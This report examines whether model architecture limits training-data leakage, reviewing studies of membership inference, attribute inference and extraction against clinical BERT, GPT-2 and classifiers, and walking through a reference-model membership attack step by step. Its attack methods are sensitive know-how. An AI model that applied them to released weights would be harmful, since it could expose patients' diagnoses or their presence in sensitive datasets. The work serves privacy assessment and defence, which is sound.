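# Does model architecture determine how much training data can be extracted?

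## What does it mean to get training data out of a model?

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the model performs well on a collection of examples. Training data leaks when someone with access to the trained model can infer that a particular record was in the collection, infer what one of its fields contained, or recover its actual wording. The best-known cases involve models that write text. Many models trained on private records cannot write text, and data holders often treat these as safer to share, but how much protection this gives is disputed.

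*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind at Antwerp University Hospital in Belgium. The team trained it on 4,470 patient notes to find names, dates and other identifying details in Dutch clinical text, so that hospitals can remove them before researchers use the notes. It caught 98.9% of the identifying text in 300 held-out notes, about as much as the two physicians who annotated them. Other hospitals could use such a tool, but the team withholds its weights, even on request, citing patient privacy, data protection law and the hospital's own rules. Anyone can download a version trained on synthetic notes, which caught 96.1%. The experiments leave open whether the withheld model memorized any of its training notes. Swapping the names in test notes changed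 performance little, but the team points out that this does not settle the question.

A hospital that wanted to publish such weights would have to work out what a stranger could learn from them. That depends partly on the task the model was trained to do.

### Four kinds of model and one sentence

An invented line from a patient's notes might be, "Maria Peeters has HIV and was admitted with pneumonia." Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word can count as one token.

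A decoder is a language model trained to predict the next token from the tokens before it. GPT and Llama are decoders, also called autoregressive or causal language models. If the training text contains "Maria Peeters has HIV", the model is trained to predict "Peeters" after "Maria" and "HIV" after "Maria Peeters has". Whenever it gives the correct token a probability below 1, training adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The trained model generates text by the same kind of prediction. As Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a separate rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added.

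An encoder processes the whole input at once and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text. Most text encoders, including BERT, are masked language models, which are trained to restore hidden tokens from the text on both sides. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), a comparison of model designs, hid 15% of the tokens, which would be one or two words in Maria's line. One pass might hide "Peeters" and another "HIV", and when "HIV" is hidden, the word "pneumonia" later in the line is a clue. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking, in which the mask covers everything to the right. A model therefore scores better on both tasks if it connects this name with this disease.

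An embedding model returns one vector for the whole input, for search or comparison. Its training typically pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, so Maria's line should land close to "HIV-positive woman with a lung infection" and far from a note about a broken wrist. Nothing in that task requires predicting a word, although many embedding models begin life as masked language models or decoders. (Embedding inversion, which recovers a text from its vector, exposes what users feed in and not what the model trained on.)

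A classifier outputs labels, such as a diagnosis code for a whole note. The Antwerp model labels every token, so the correct labels for Maria's line are "start of a patient's name", "continuation of the name", and then "nothing identifying" seven times. Hellemans and colleagues built it by adding two output layers to RobBERT-2023, an encoder for general Dutch text, and training it on the annotated notes for 17 passes. The hospital's notes affected the weights only through this labelling task. The model had to mark "Peeters" as a name but never had to produce the word, though it had 17 passes to adjust to that note.

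Encoders, embedding models and classifiers are the non-generative models, which are not meant to output text. Diffusion language models have features of both generative and non-generative models. They train by restoring hidden tokens, much as BERT does, but generate text by starting from hidden tokens and filling them in over many steps.

### What "architecture" covers

People who say that architecture protects training data may be referring to the network structure, the training objective, or the reachable outputs. Network structure is how the layers connect, especially whether the computation for one token can use the text on both sides of it or only the text to its left. The training objective is the task that the weights are adjusted to perform. Reachable outputs are whatever a user can get from the released model, which may be text, probabilities, vectors, or only a label.

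A model's structure and training objective constrain each other, but they are separate choices. The 2022 comparison trained one-way networks on next-token prediction and, separately, on restoring hidden spans of text. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) trained decoders to predict the next token, then used them to represent text, which is an encoder's job. It found that this approach had clear advantages in data efficiency, and that next-token training followed by masking worked better than masking alone. So a data holder who hears that a model is "an encoder" learns what it is for but little about how it was trained. The outputs a user can reach are tied even less closely to structure. A company can offer the same masked model as a service that returns only vectors, or as a download that includes the word-predicting layer.

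Finding out which of the three determines leakage requires models that differ in only one of them, and such models are scarce. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced a suite of encoders and decoders with the same data, architecture and training recipe, and its developers describe it as the first to allow a fair comparison. The decoders and diffusion models in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) match in width, number of layers and number of attention heads, but structure and objective still change together, because the decoders attend one way and predict the next token while the diffusion models attend both ways and fill in masks. Size can differ too. In the 2022 comparison, models that join an encoder to a decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoders had 4.8 billion, because the researchers wanted to equalize the computation used in training.

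These projects were all designed to compare performance. Comparisons of leakage are usually less controlled, pairing an encoder with a decoder that differs in size, training text and the output used for the attack. If one model leaks more, architecture is at best a tentative explanation.

### What the attacker holds and what the attacker learns

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or part of one, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it trains on, so the simplest method takes an unusually low error on a record as a hint that it was one of them. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so stronger attacks correct for this with a reference model, which is similar but never trained on the target records.

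Learning only whether a record was in the training data can harm the person it describes. If a developer announces that it trained a model on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, an attacker who establishes that Maria's record was among them learns her HIV status without seeing her notes. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives much the same example and describes two ways membership can hurt someone. The record may contain a confidential field that the attacker can then attach to the person, or being listed in the dataset may itself be the secret, as with an addiction treatment programme. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same point about medical studies of rare diseases.

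The harm from a membership test depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with Maria's full discharge note learns nothing from the test, since the note names the disease. The test can only do harm if the attacker has less revealing data that still closely match the training record. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scenario. A researcher has a tissue slide from a known patient, feeds it to a public model trained on a breast cancer cohort, and notices that the resulting vectors look like those of training examples. This reveals that the patient was in the cohort, even though the model output no label or image.

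Jebreel and colleagues doubt that these conditions often occur together. If the training set covers only part of a population, someone else may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If it covers everyone, learning that the target is in it reveals nothing new. They conclude that developers may be losing accuracy unnecessarily when they defend against these attacks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to provably limit any one record's effect. The objection seems strong for a general hospital, where being a patient reveals little, but weaker for the HIV clinic, where everyone on the list shares the sensitive fact. Jebreel and colleagues themselves accept that membership in such a list can violate privacy by itself. The remaining doubt in that case is whether the attack is reliable when it identifies someone as a member.

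In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person whose record was in the training data uses the model to infer a missing one. The attacker might know Maria's name, her age and that she had pneumonia, and want the underlying diagnosis. A correct answer exposes a new fact about her, but it may not come from her record, because a model that has learned general medical statistics might give the same answer for a stranger with the same symptoms.

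Extraction means making a model produce all or part of a training example. The attacker may start with no information about anyone. Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine a clinician typing "Follow up with cardiology" into one patient's discharge summary and the software completing the line with another patient's name and a phone number. In another of their scenarios, a generic request for a brain scan returns a near-replica of a real one. Extraction exposes the content itself, possibly with a name attached, but that content isn't always private. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that an exact match with a training note may be a template or the stock wording for a normal examination, shared by thousands of patients. Its framework grades attacks by what the attacker already knows, from public demographic facts to privileged clinical data.

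An attacker may also need one attack to check the result of another. A model that writes out a plausible patient note may have invented it, and the attacker then needs something like a membership test to find out whether the patient exists.

### Memorized text that nobody can extract

A model has memorized a training example if its weights hold information about that particular example, whether or not anyone can get it out. Memorization is therefore broader than extraction, and work on books shows the difference clearly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 decoders on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B drew attention as an exception. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced almost the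 whole book.

Lemley and Cooper then describe running the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model produced fluent prose that did not match the book but included names of characters that the prompt had not supplied. The weights therefore contained some information about the novel, perhaps from the book or from other people's writing about it, but the procedure failed to extract the text.

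A model can strongly memorize a passage and still almost never output it, partly because the probability that a decoder produces one exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorization by comparing training text with similar text that the model had never trained on. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, some passages with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ were still too likely to be anything but memorized, although no attacker could run the model often enough to see one. The comparison also showed that a good share of what looked like extraction from the decoder OLMo 2 32B was ordinary predictability. On ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages, the model completed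 endings it had never trained on about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

On this account, a failed extraction is not evidence that a text was absent from the training data or from the weights. The usual extraction test cannot be run on models that do not generate text, such as classifiers, so what they memorized remains an open question.

### Through an interface, or with the weights in hand

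Tonekaboni and colleagues write that a developer can release a clinical model to the public through a web page, through a programming interface (API) that other software can query, or as a download of the weights. An attacker using a web page or an API sees only what the operator chooses to return, which might be text without probabilities or a label without a confidence score. The operator can also limit the number of queries, log them and filter the answers. Lemley and Cooper observe that a filter may stop a memorized passage from reaching the user while the passage stays in the weights.

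Someone who has downloaded the weights faces none of these limits. They can compute the model's error on any record they hold, read its internal vectors, try as many prompts as their hardware allows and train the model further. With the Antwerp model, they could discard the two labelling layers and work directly with the encoder underneath, or fit a new output layer. The model is intended to output only labels, but that doesn't restrict someone who has the file, and the hospital can't take the file back.

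NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker can only submit queries, white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and gray-box for anything in between. Under these definitions, someone who downloads a model's weights but doesn't know its training data is a gray-box attacker, although many researchers call this white-box too.

### How to score an attack

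A membership attack scores each record and flags it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a model was trained on notes from ten patients but not on notes from ten others. Two hypothetical attacks rank all twenty patients from highest score to lowest, with M marking a member and n a non-member.

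| Attack | Ranking | AUC | Members flagged before the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | M M n M n M n M n M n n M n M n M n M n | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Blunt | n n M M M M M M M M M M n n n n n n n n | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |

AUC is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. *ReCaLL* (2024), a paper on one such attack, explains that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten members and ten non-members make 100 pairs. In the blunt ranking, each member outscores eight of the ten non-members, so the member scores higher in 80 pairs and the AUC is 0.8. In the sharp ranking, the member scores higher in only 60 pairs, so the AUC is 0.6 and the attack looks worse. But the sharp attack is much more dangerous for the two patients at the top of its list, because the attacker can name both without a mistake. The blunt attack's two most confident accusations are both false.

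A membership inference attack can beat chance overall and still be unreliable on the examples it ranks as most likely to be members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack on an image classifier, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, while *ReCaLL* uses 1%. A test with ten non-members can't measure either rate, because a single false positive is already 10%. Measuring at 0.1% takes at least a thousand non-members.

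Members are also usually rarer than half. If a fraction p of the people an attacker might test are members, the share of accusations that are correct, called precision, is

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues set p at 10%. Lower the blunt attack's threshold until it flags every member, and it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its precision is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or 36%, so nearly two in three of the people it names were never in the data. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95%. An attack that catches a fifth of the members would meet that bar only with a false positive rate of about 0.12% or less, which is close to the level Carlini and colleagues recommend, although the two groups disagree about how worrying these attacks are.

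The right value of p depends on the attacker. For an employer who already suspects that Maria attends the HIV clinic, p is much higher than 10%. If p is 50%, a flag from the same blunt attack would be correct 83% of the time.

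## Why have non-generative models been thought safe to share?

The first developers to publish language models trained on hospital notes gave practical reasons for doing so and did not claim that the architecture protected patients. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues trained BERT further on about 2 million notes and put the weights online (*Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, 2019). Training had taken 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor, more computing than some laboratories could manage, and the team wanted others to build on the result. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, whose curators had already replaced names and other identifiers with placeholders. Another group's similar model, *ClinicalBERT* (2019), appeared the same month.

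Over the next two years, whether developers published a model seems to have depended on the text it was trained on. Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021), in *KART*, noted that developers had published several BERT models trained on manually anonymized clinical records, but had not released two others, EhrBERT and AlphaBERT, also trained on clinical records. They knew of no guidelines for deciding which models to release. *AMMU* (2021), a survey of biomedical language models, said that developers cannot publicly release models they pretrained on proprietary records, because models leak training data.

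In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted passages of training text from GPT-2, a decoder, including the names, addresses and telephone numbers of real people. Biomedical researchers mostly used BERT, so they wanted to know whether it had the same weakness. BERT is a masked model. Unlike a decoder, it has no obvious procedure for generating text, and the text that researchers get out of it is often clumsy. *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2021) argued that for privacy this is "a feature and not a bug". Vakili also put it more cautiously: "being a poor generator may be a feature".

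Non-generative models have been thought safe to share because people assumed that a model that generates text poorly cannot reproduce its training data. This argument concerns the training objective and the outputs a user can obtain more than network structure. It covers only extraction, not membership inference. The evidence for it comes mainly from four studies, three of which used MIMIC-III.

### Asking BERT for a patient's diagnosis

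*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest set of attacks. It examines whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model trained on notes that still contain names. The notes in MIMIC-III have placeholders instead of names, so the researchers used census data to invent names for all 46,520 patients and filled them in. The notes of 27,906 patients then mentioned the patient by name, and the researchers trained BERT on these modified notes.

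They also trained versions that should have memorized more easily. For one, Name Insertion, they put the patient's name at the start of every sentence. For another, Template Only, they replaced the notes with one sentence for each condition in a patient's record, all in the same form, stating that the named patient has that condition.

In the first attack, the researchers gave the model a line such as "Mr. Smith is a patient with" followed by a blank, and scored each possible condition by how well it fitted the blank. They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that a condition the patient has outranks one the patient does not have. With diagnoses from the hospital's ICD-9 billing codes, the base model, trained on the notes with names filled in, had an AUC of 0.614.

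That is above 0.5, but a model can beat 0.5 without any information about individuals, because high blood pressure is a better guess than a rare tumour for almost anyone. To measure this effect, the researchers used the same list of conditions for every patient, ranked only by how common they were. This ranking scored 0.926, so an attacker would do far better with a table of common diagnoses than with the model.

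The Template Only model leaked more, scoring 0.784 on a second set of conditions extracted from the notes with a program called MedCAT. Some of that could again come from common conditions, but a test on names avoids the problem. The researchers gave each model a patient's first name, hid the last name, and checked whether the model predicted the right last name more easily for the 27,906 patients named in the notes than for the rest. The base model's AUC was 0.503 and Template Only's was 0.733. A masked model can therefore memorize names well enough for a simple test to detect, at least when the training text contains little else.

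The researchers also attacked the model's vectors. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a BERT vector whether a patient has a condition. An attacker would need the true answers for some of the patients to do this. The probe scored 0.917 when they gave BERT a name and a condition, and 0.932 when they left the name out, so it had apparently learned which conditions are common but nothing useful about the patients. They then trained a separate probe for each condition, which removes the advantage of knowing what is common. Averaged over groups of rarer and more common conditions, the AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.58.

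Next they measured the cosine similarity between each name's vector and the vectors of the conditions. If the model had linked patients to their diseases, a name should be closer to that patient's conditions than to others. On average it was slightly further away, even with Name Insertion. Static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did show a small leak on that text. A classifier that predicted from a name's vector whether the name had appeared in the notes scored 0.508, compared with 0.498 when the vectors came from an ordinary BERT that had never trained on the notes.

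### What the 23.5% figure means

In their last attack, Lehman and colleagues sampled 500,000 short texts from the base model by repeatedly hiding a token and having the model fill it in again. Among the sentences that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also contained a condition that patient had, which looks like a serious leak.

Several details weaken that reading. An ordinary BERT, which had no access to the notes, produced a matching condition 12.2% of the time. The Name Insertion model, whose training text tied every sentence to a name, did so only 4.2% of the time, perhaps because its output was poor and had many names but few conditions. The software that found the names also counted ordinary words such as "young" and "date" as names. Patients had an average of 29.5 different conditions each, so a guess at a common condition would often be right.

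Vakili and Dalianis reexamined the same texts and also counted the wrong conditions. Of the sentences with a patient's name, 28.3% contained a condition that the patient did not have. An attacker who believed every pairing would be wrong more often than right. The ten most common conditions made up most of those in the texts, and many, such as "pain" and "edema", reveal little about anyone. About a tenth of the supposed hits depended on the name, or word, "Max". A sentence also counted as a hit if any patient with that first or last name had the condition, a test that is easy to meet when many patients share a first name.

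Even so, the model trained on the notes matched names to conditions about twice as often as ordinary BERT. It may have memorized some patients, or it may only have learned which conditions intensive care notes tend to mention. Lehman and colleagues called the result intriguing but inconclusive. Shuffling the names among the generated sentences and counting the matches again would help separate the two explanations. If the rate stayed near 23.5%, that would suggest the model had only learned which conditions are common in the notes.

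### Better text, and other data

Vakili and Dalianis thought Lehman and colleagues had sampled too narrowly in their attack, by choosing each token from only the 40 most likely. They attacked the same model with looser sampling rules and more rounds of refilling, and generated 50,000 texts with each rule. The new texts were closer to real clinical notes by several measures of diversity and word frequency. The table gives the share of sentences with a patient's name that also contained a correct condition, and the share that contained an incorrect one.

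| Study and rule for choosing tokens | Right condition | Wrong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 40 likeliest | 23.53% | 28.33% |
| Vakili and Dalianis, 1,000 likeliest | 24.06% | 28.28% |
| Vakili and Dalianis, likeliest tokens that cover 99% of the probability | 24.72% | 28.25% |
| Vakili and Dalianis, likeliest tokens that cover 95% of the probability | 25.51% | 29.33% |

Vakili and Dalianis concluded that the risk is small and that better sampling is unlikely to change this much. But their result counts against the idea that poor writing protects patients. If it did, better text should have exposed more people, and the rates hardly changed. Either the model had stored few links between names and conditions, or counting names that appear near conditions is too crude to find the links it had. The second is a real possibility, because they also found text that the model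 had probably memorized from one clinical note, including the (invented) name Coleman and a mention of jerking movements.

Nakamura and colleagues tried different attacks on BERT. According to Vakili and Dalianis, an early version of the study used sentences containing a patient's full name and calculated the probabilities BERT gave to the correct first and last names. The probabilities were small, so Nakamura and colleagues concluded that BERT was not susceptible. Vakili and Dalianis objected that neural networks often give inaccurate probabilities. A small probability is also weak evidence on its own, as the tests of Llama on books showed.

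In a later version, Nakamura and colleagues varied what the attacker knows. They trained one BERT model from scratch on 100,000 MIMIC-III notes with invented personal details added, and a second on the same notes without them. They generated at least 10,000 documents from each model and extracted pairs of names and diseases. In the case most favourable to the attacker, they knew the patients' full names and had the anonymized notes. For every 10,000 documents, the first model yielded 351 correct pairs out of 10,049, or 3.50%. The second model, whose training notes contained no names, yielded 306 out of 9,721, or 3.14%. Nakamura and colleagues inferred that most of the correct pairs were probably lucky guesses. When the attacker did not know the names, none of the pairs was correct.

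The fourth study is the closest to the Antwerp model because it attacked classifiers. In *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to sort 6,000 Enron emails into seven folders, and about 344,000 blog posts into 39 topics. They then replaced the layer that outputs the label with BERT's original word-predicting layer. They generated 20,000 texts from each model and searched them for people, organizations, places and numbers from the training data.

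Diera and colleagues found at most 9.3% of these items for the emails and 6.2% for the blogs. The 9.3% came from an ordinary BERT that had never trained on the emails. They think such a model produces short, simple names by chance when it joins common pieces of words. They also trained classifiers with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 9.79 for the emails (a smaller epsilon limits any one record's effect more tightly). This reduced the share of items found to at most 1.4%, but it also reduced accuracy at sorting the emails from 86% to 68%.

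Ordinary BERT is a sound control, and the comparison shows that this attack recovered almost nothing specific to the training data, though it may be weaker evidence about what the weights held. After removing names that also appeared in BERT's original training data, Diera and colleagues found 4.1% of the remaining people's names in the output of ordinary BERT, but only 2.3% in the output of the fully retrained email classifier. Memorizing the emails can't explain why the classifier's rate was lower. More likely, retraining on labels damaged the model's ability to write, since the word-predicting layer came from the original model and no longer fitted the layers beneath it.

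The conclusions grew firmer from one study to the next. Lehman and colleagues wrote that they were "mostly unable to meaningfully expose" patient information with simple methods. Vakili and Dalianis called the risk of a successful attack small. Diera and colleagues, citing the earlier failure as support, wrote in their abstract that BERT is "unlikely to emit personal or privacy sensitive named entities". In their conclusion, however, they allowed that more advanced methods might succeed.

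### Do failed attacks make a release safe?

The four studies agree only that hand-written templates and sampled text did not reliably link patients to their diseases in BERT models trained on notes where names are rare. A data holder who wants to publish a model's weights needs much more evidence than this.

Only about 10,000 of the 77 million sentences in Lehman and colleagues' training text, or 0.013%, contained both a patient's first and last name. A model has little chance to learn a link that the text so rarely states. Lehman and colleagues anticipated this objection with Name Insertion. It mostly made no difference, which counts in BERT's favour, but it did matter in one test, which ranked the names in the generated text by how much more probable each was under the trained model than under ordinary BERT. With Name Insertion, 84 of the top 100 names belonged to patients named in the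 notes, compared with 16 for the base model. Lehman and colleagues also warned that results might differ at hospitals where staff write notes differently.

The attacks were simple too, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledged. Mireshghallah and colleagues later found much stronger signs of membership in masked models trained on clinical notes by comparing them with a reference model. The choice of prompt also matters. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* (2024) compared five hand-written prompts with 400 automatically generated ones, using masked models retrained to label names. Many of the generated prompts were significantly better at distinguishing names in the training data from names that were not. Removing the least important words from a prompt could improve it further, even when the result was ungrammatical. So a few sensible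 hand-written sentences are probably not the strongest test of what a model has memorized.

An attack can also fail because the attacker knows too little. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* tested a decoder and found that an attacker with only public demographic facts extracted very little exact training text and guessed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the attacker had the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained exact training text, and the attacker could predict a record of abortion with an AUC of 0.91 and HIV with 0.82. Some of the copied text was only template wording, and the numbers do not carry over to BERT because the model was a decoder. But the first attack alone would have made this model look safe, and tests of BERT can mislead in the same way.

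The contrast with GPT-2 is also limited as evidence about architecture, because the models differed in size. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that extraction is much less of a risk for BERT than for GPT-2. But the GPT-2 model that leaked most had 1.5 billion parameters, while the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million. Lehman and Johnson (2023), in *Clinical-T5*, pointed out that a GPT-2 model of that smaller size leaked very little. Diera and colleagues thought BERT's size was the most likely reason for its resistance, and named its training objective as another possible reason. If size is the main cause, a much larger encoder might be less resistant.

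Finally, "cannot write" does not describe a downloaded model very well, because anyone with the weights can replace the output layer, as Diera and colleagues did. Anyone with the weights can also later try methods that nobody had thought of when the hospital ran its tests.

Lehman and colleagues did not take their own results to mean that models could be freely published, and advised others to "only consider releasing models trained over fully deidentified data". They shared their own models, which contain only invented names, through PhysioNet, a repository that restricts such files to approved users who have signed a data use agreement. In the description there, *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021), they said they wanted other researchers to try stronger attacks.

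Their advice moves the safeguard from the model to the data. If the notes contain no identifiers, a model can't reveal them, whatever its architecture. This protects patients better than a model's poor writing does, but Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that a model trained on records without identifiers can still leak enough information to re-identify a patient. Someone who knows the patient may recognize them from a rare disease combined with an unusual series of admissions.

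### How developers have used the argument

Developers have since treated models with a decoder as the greater risk. Lehman and Johnson trained Clinical-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models, on de-identified MIMIC notes. They wrote that leakage is "especially more likely for models that contain a decoder component", told users not to distribute the models, and put the weights behind PhysioNet's access controls. Anyone can download the encoder that Alsentzer and colleagues had earlier trained on notes from the same database. The two releases reflect the view that an encoder needs less protection, although nobody had shown that Clinical-T5 leaked more.

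More recent encoders are also public. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) describes an encoder trained on what its developers call the largest dataset yet used for a biomedical or clinical encoder. They released the weights and checkpoints saved during training. Some of the notes in the training data had placeholders instead of identifiers. Others had realistic substitutes, which the developers included so that the model would learn how names and places appear in normal sentences. If the model reproduced a name from the notes with substitutes, the name should be invented, provided that whoever prepared the notes replaced every real one.

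Other developers have not assumed that an encoder is safe to share because it generates text poorly. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) notes that "many hospitals wish to share their models" and says that they must first ensure the models have not memorized personal information. It proposes a method for BERT-like models, which are trained to restore hidden words. The researchers never hide words that could identify a person, so the model is not trained to predict them.

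In *Shareable Artificial Intelligence to Extract Cancer Outcomes from Electronic Health Records*, Kehl, Trukhanov and colleagues (2024) at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute trained encoder-based classifiers to read cancer patients' records and output labels such as "progression". They confirmed that text classifiers trained directly on patient records were vulnerable to membership inference, and did not publish those trained on their own patients' records. Instead, they used those models to label de-identified MIMIC documents, trained new classifiers on the labelled documents, and shared the new ones with approved PhysioNet users.

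## Can an attacker tell whose records trained a masked language model?

The failed attacks on clinical BERT tried to extract diagnoses or text. Membership inference tries only to determine whether the model trained on a text that the attacker already has, perhaps a few lines of Maria's discharge note. It uses the probabilities that a masked model assigns to hidden words, so the model doesn't have to generate text.

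Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT). They trained the public version of each model for four passes on hospital notes, mainly from MIMIC-III and from UMass Memorial Health Care, using 70% of the patients and keeping the other 30% as non-members. Their simplest attack called a text a member if the model's error on it (the loss) was below the average for the training data.

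They measured success by the attack's advantage:

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

An attack that flags 57% of members and 50% of non-members has an advantage of 7 points. Guessing at random scores zero, and a perfect attack scores 100.

The highest advantage was about 7%, against GPT-2. It came from an attack that is stronger than the loss threshold but requires the model's weights. The attacker computes how much training on each text would change each layer of the network, since a text the model has already fitted should require smaller changes. A small classifier, trained on texts whose membership the attacker knows, then separates members from non-members. BERT leaked less than GPT-2 under every attack, and DistilBERT generally leaked least. The loss threshold had only a small advantage against BERT. On a third set of notes, from the Veterans Health Administration,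 its advantage was 1.3% after one pass of training and 2.0% after four. Averaging the loss over all of a patient's notes raised the last figure to 2.9%.

An advantage of 7% means that on an equal mix of members and non-members the attack is right 53.5% of the time. The figures for masked models were lower. Jagannatha and colleagues suggested that random masking protects the training data, because the words that the attacker hides will usually differ from those hidden during training. But GPT-2 and BERT differ in both structure and objective, so the comparison can't show that masking was the cause. The averages also understate the risk for some patients, because the models tended to leak more about those with rarer combinations of diagnoses.

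### Correcting for how hard a text is

A low loss may only mean a text is easy to predict, as with stock wording such as "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally". Masked words in a sentence with a rare surname and an unexpected diagnosis are hard to predict even after the model has trained on it. A strict loss threshold therefore misses unusual training sentences, and a loose one flags ordinary sentences the model never trained on.

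In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) corrected for this with a reference model. Their four-step attack targeted the BERT models that Lehman and colleagues had trained on MIMIC-III notes with invented names.

1. Hide a random 15% of the text's tokens, ask the clinical model for the probability of each hidden token, and add up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Repeat with new random masks and average the sums. The result is called the text's energy, E. It is low when the model fills the blanks easily.
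2. Compute the energy of the same text under the reference model.
3. Subtract the second energy from the first.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, call the text a member.

The researchers averaged over only ten masks because a 60-token text with nine tokens hidden has about 15 billion possible masks.

Invented numbers for three sentences show the effect of subtracting.

| Text | In the training notes? | Energy, clinical model | Energy, reference model | Difference |
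|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally. | No | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Maria Peeters has HIV and was admitted with pneumonia. | Yes | 4.0 | 8.5 | −4.5 |
| Jan Claes has lupus and was admitted with sepsis. | No | 7.8 | 8.6 | −0.8 |

An attacker who used the loss alone would pick out the stock phrase instead of Maria's sentence. The difference in loss identifies her sentence because it is hard to predict in general but much less hard for this model.

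The subtraction also has a justification in statistics. The standard way to choose between two explanations of some data is to compare how probable the data are under each, and here the explanations are the two models. A decoder gives a text's probability directly, as a product of next-token probabilities. A masked model doesn't, since it only fills blanks. The researchers got round this by treating the energy as if it defined a probability:

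p(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

Here s is the text and Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible text, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z. But the attack needs only the logarithm of a ratio, with R marking the reference model:

log [p_R(s) / p(s)] = E(s) − E_R(s) + (log Z − log Z_R)

The term in brackets depends on the two models, not on the text, so it shifts every text's score by the same amount. The shift doesn't change how the texts rank, and the attacker can adjust the threshold to account for it.

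### How much better the attack worked

The researchers tested sequences of 20 to 60 tokens. Half came from the training notes, and half came from MIMIC-III patients whose notes they say the models had not trained on. They compared the new attack with one that used only the clinical model's loss.

| Test against clinical BERT | Loss alone | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, single sequences | 0.662 | 0.900 |
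| Members caught at a 10% false positive rate | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, all of a patient's notes together | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| AUC, model trained with a name before every sentence | 0.561 | 0.960 |

The figures at a 1% false positive rate are the most worrying. They come from an appendix column labeled "short", apparently by mistake, since its AUCs match those the main text gives for long sequences. The AUC for sequences of 10 to 20 tokens was lower, at 0.830.

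The attack also needed little compute. The researchers trained no models, using a public BERT trained on PubMed abstracts as their reference, and the scoring took 18 hours on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. With an ordinary BERT as the reference, the AUC fell only to 0.883. The size of the target also made little difference, as the attack's AUC against the larger BERT was 0.904.

An attacker does need the probabilities of the hidden tokens, which a download that includes the word-predicting layer provides. A service that returns only vectors or labels blocks this version of the attack, though embedding models and classifiers give off other signals. Hiding probabilities may not be enough for models that write. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, estimated a decoder's probabilities from its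 generated text and matched the AUC of an attack that used the real ones, 0.64. (Members and non-members in that test came from different years, so the comparison means more than the number.)

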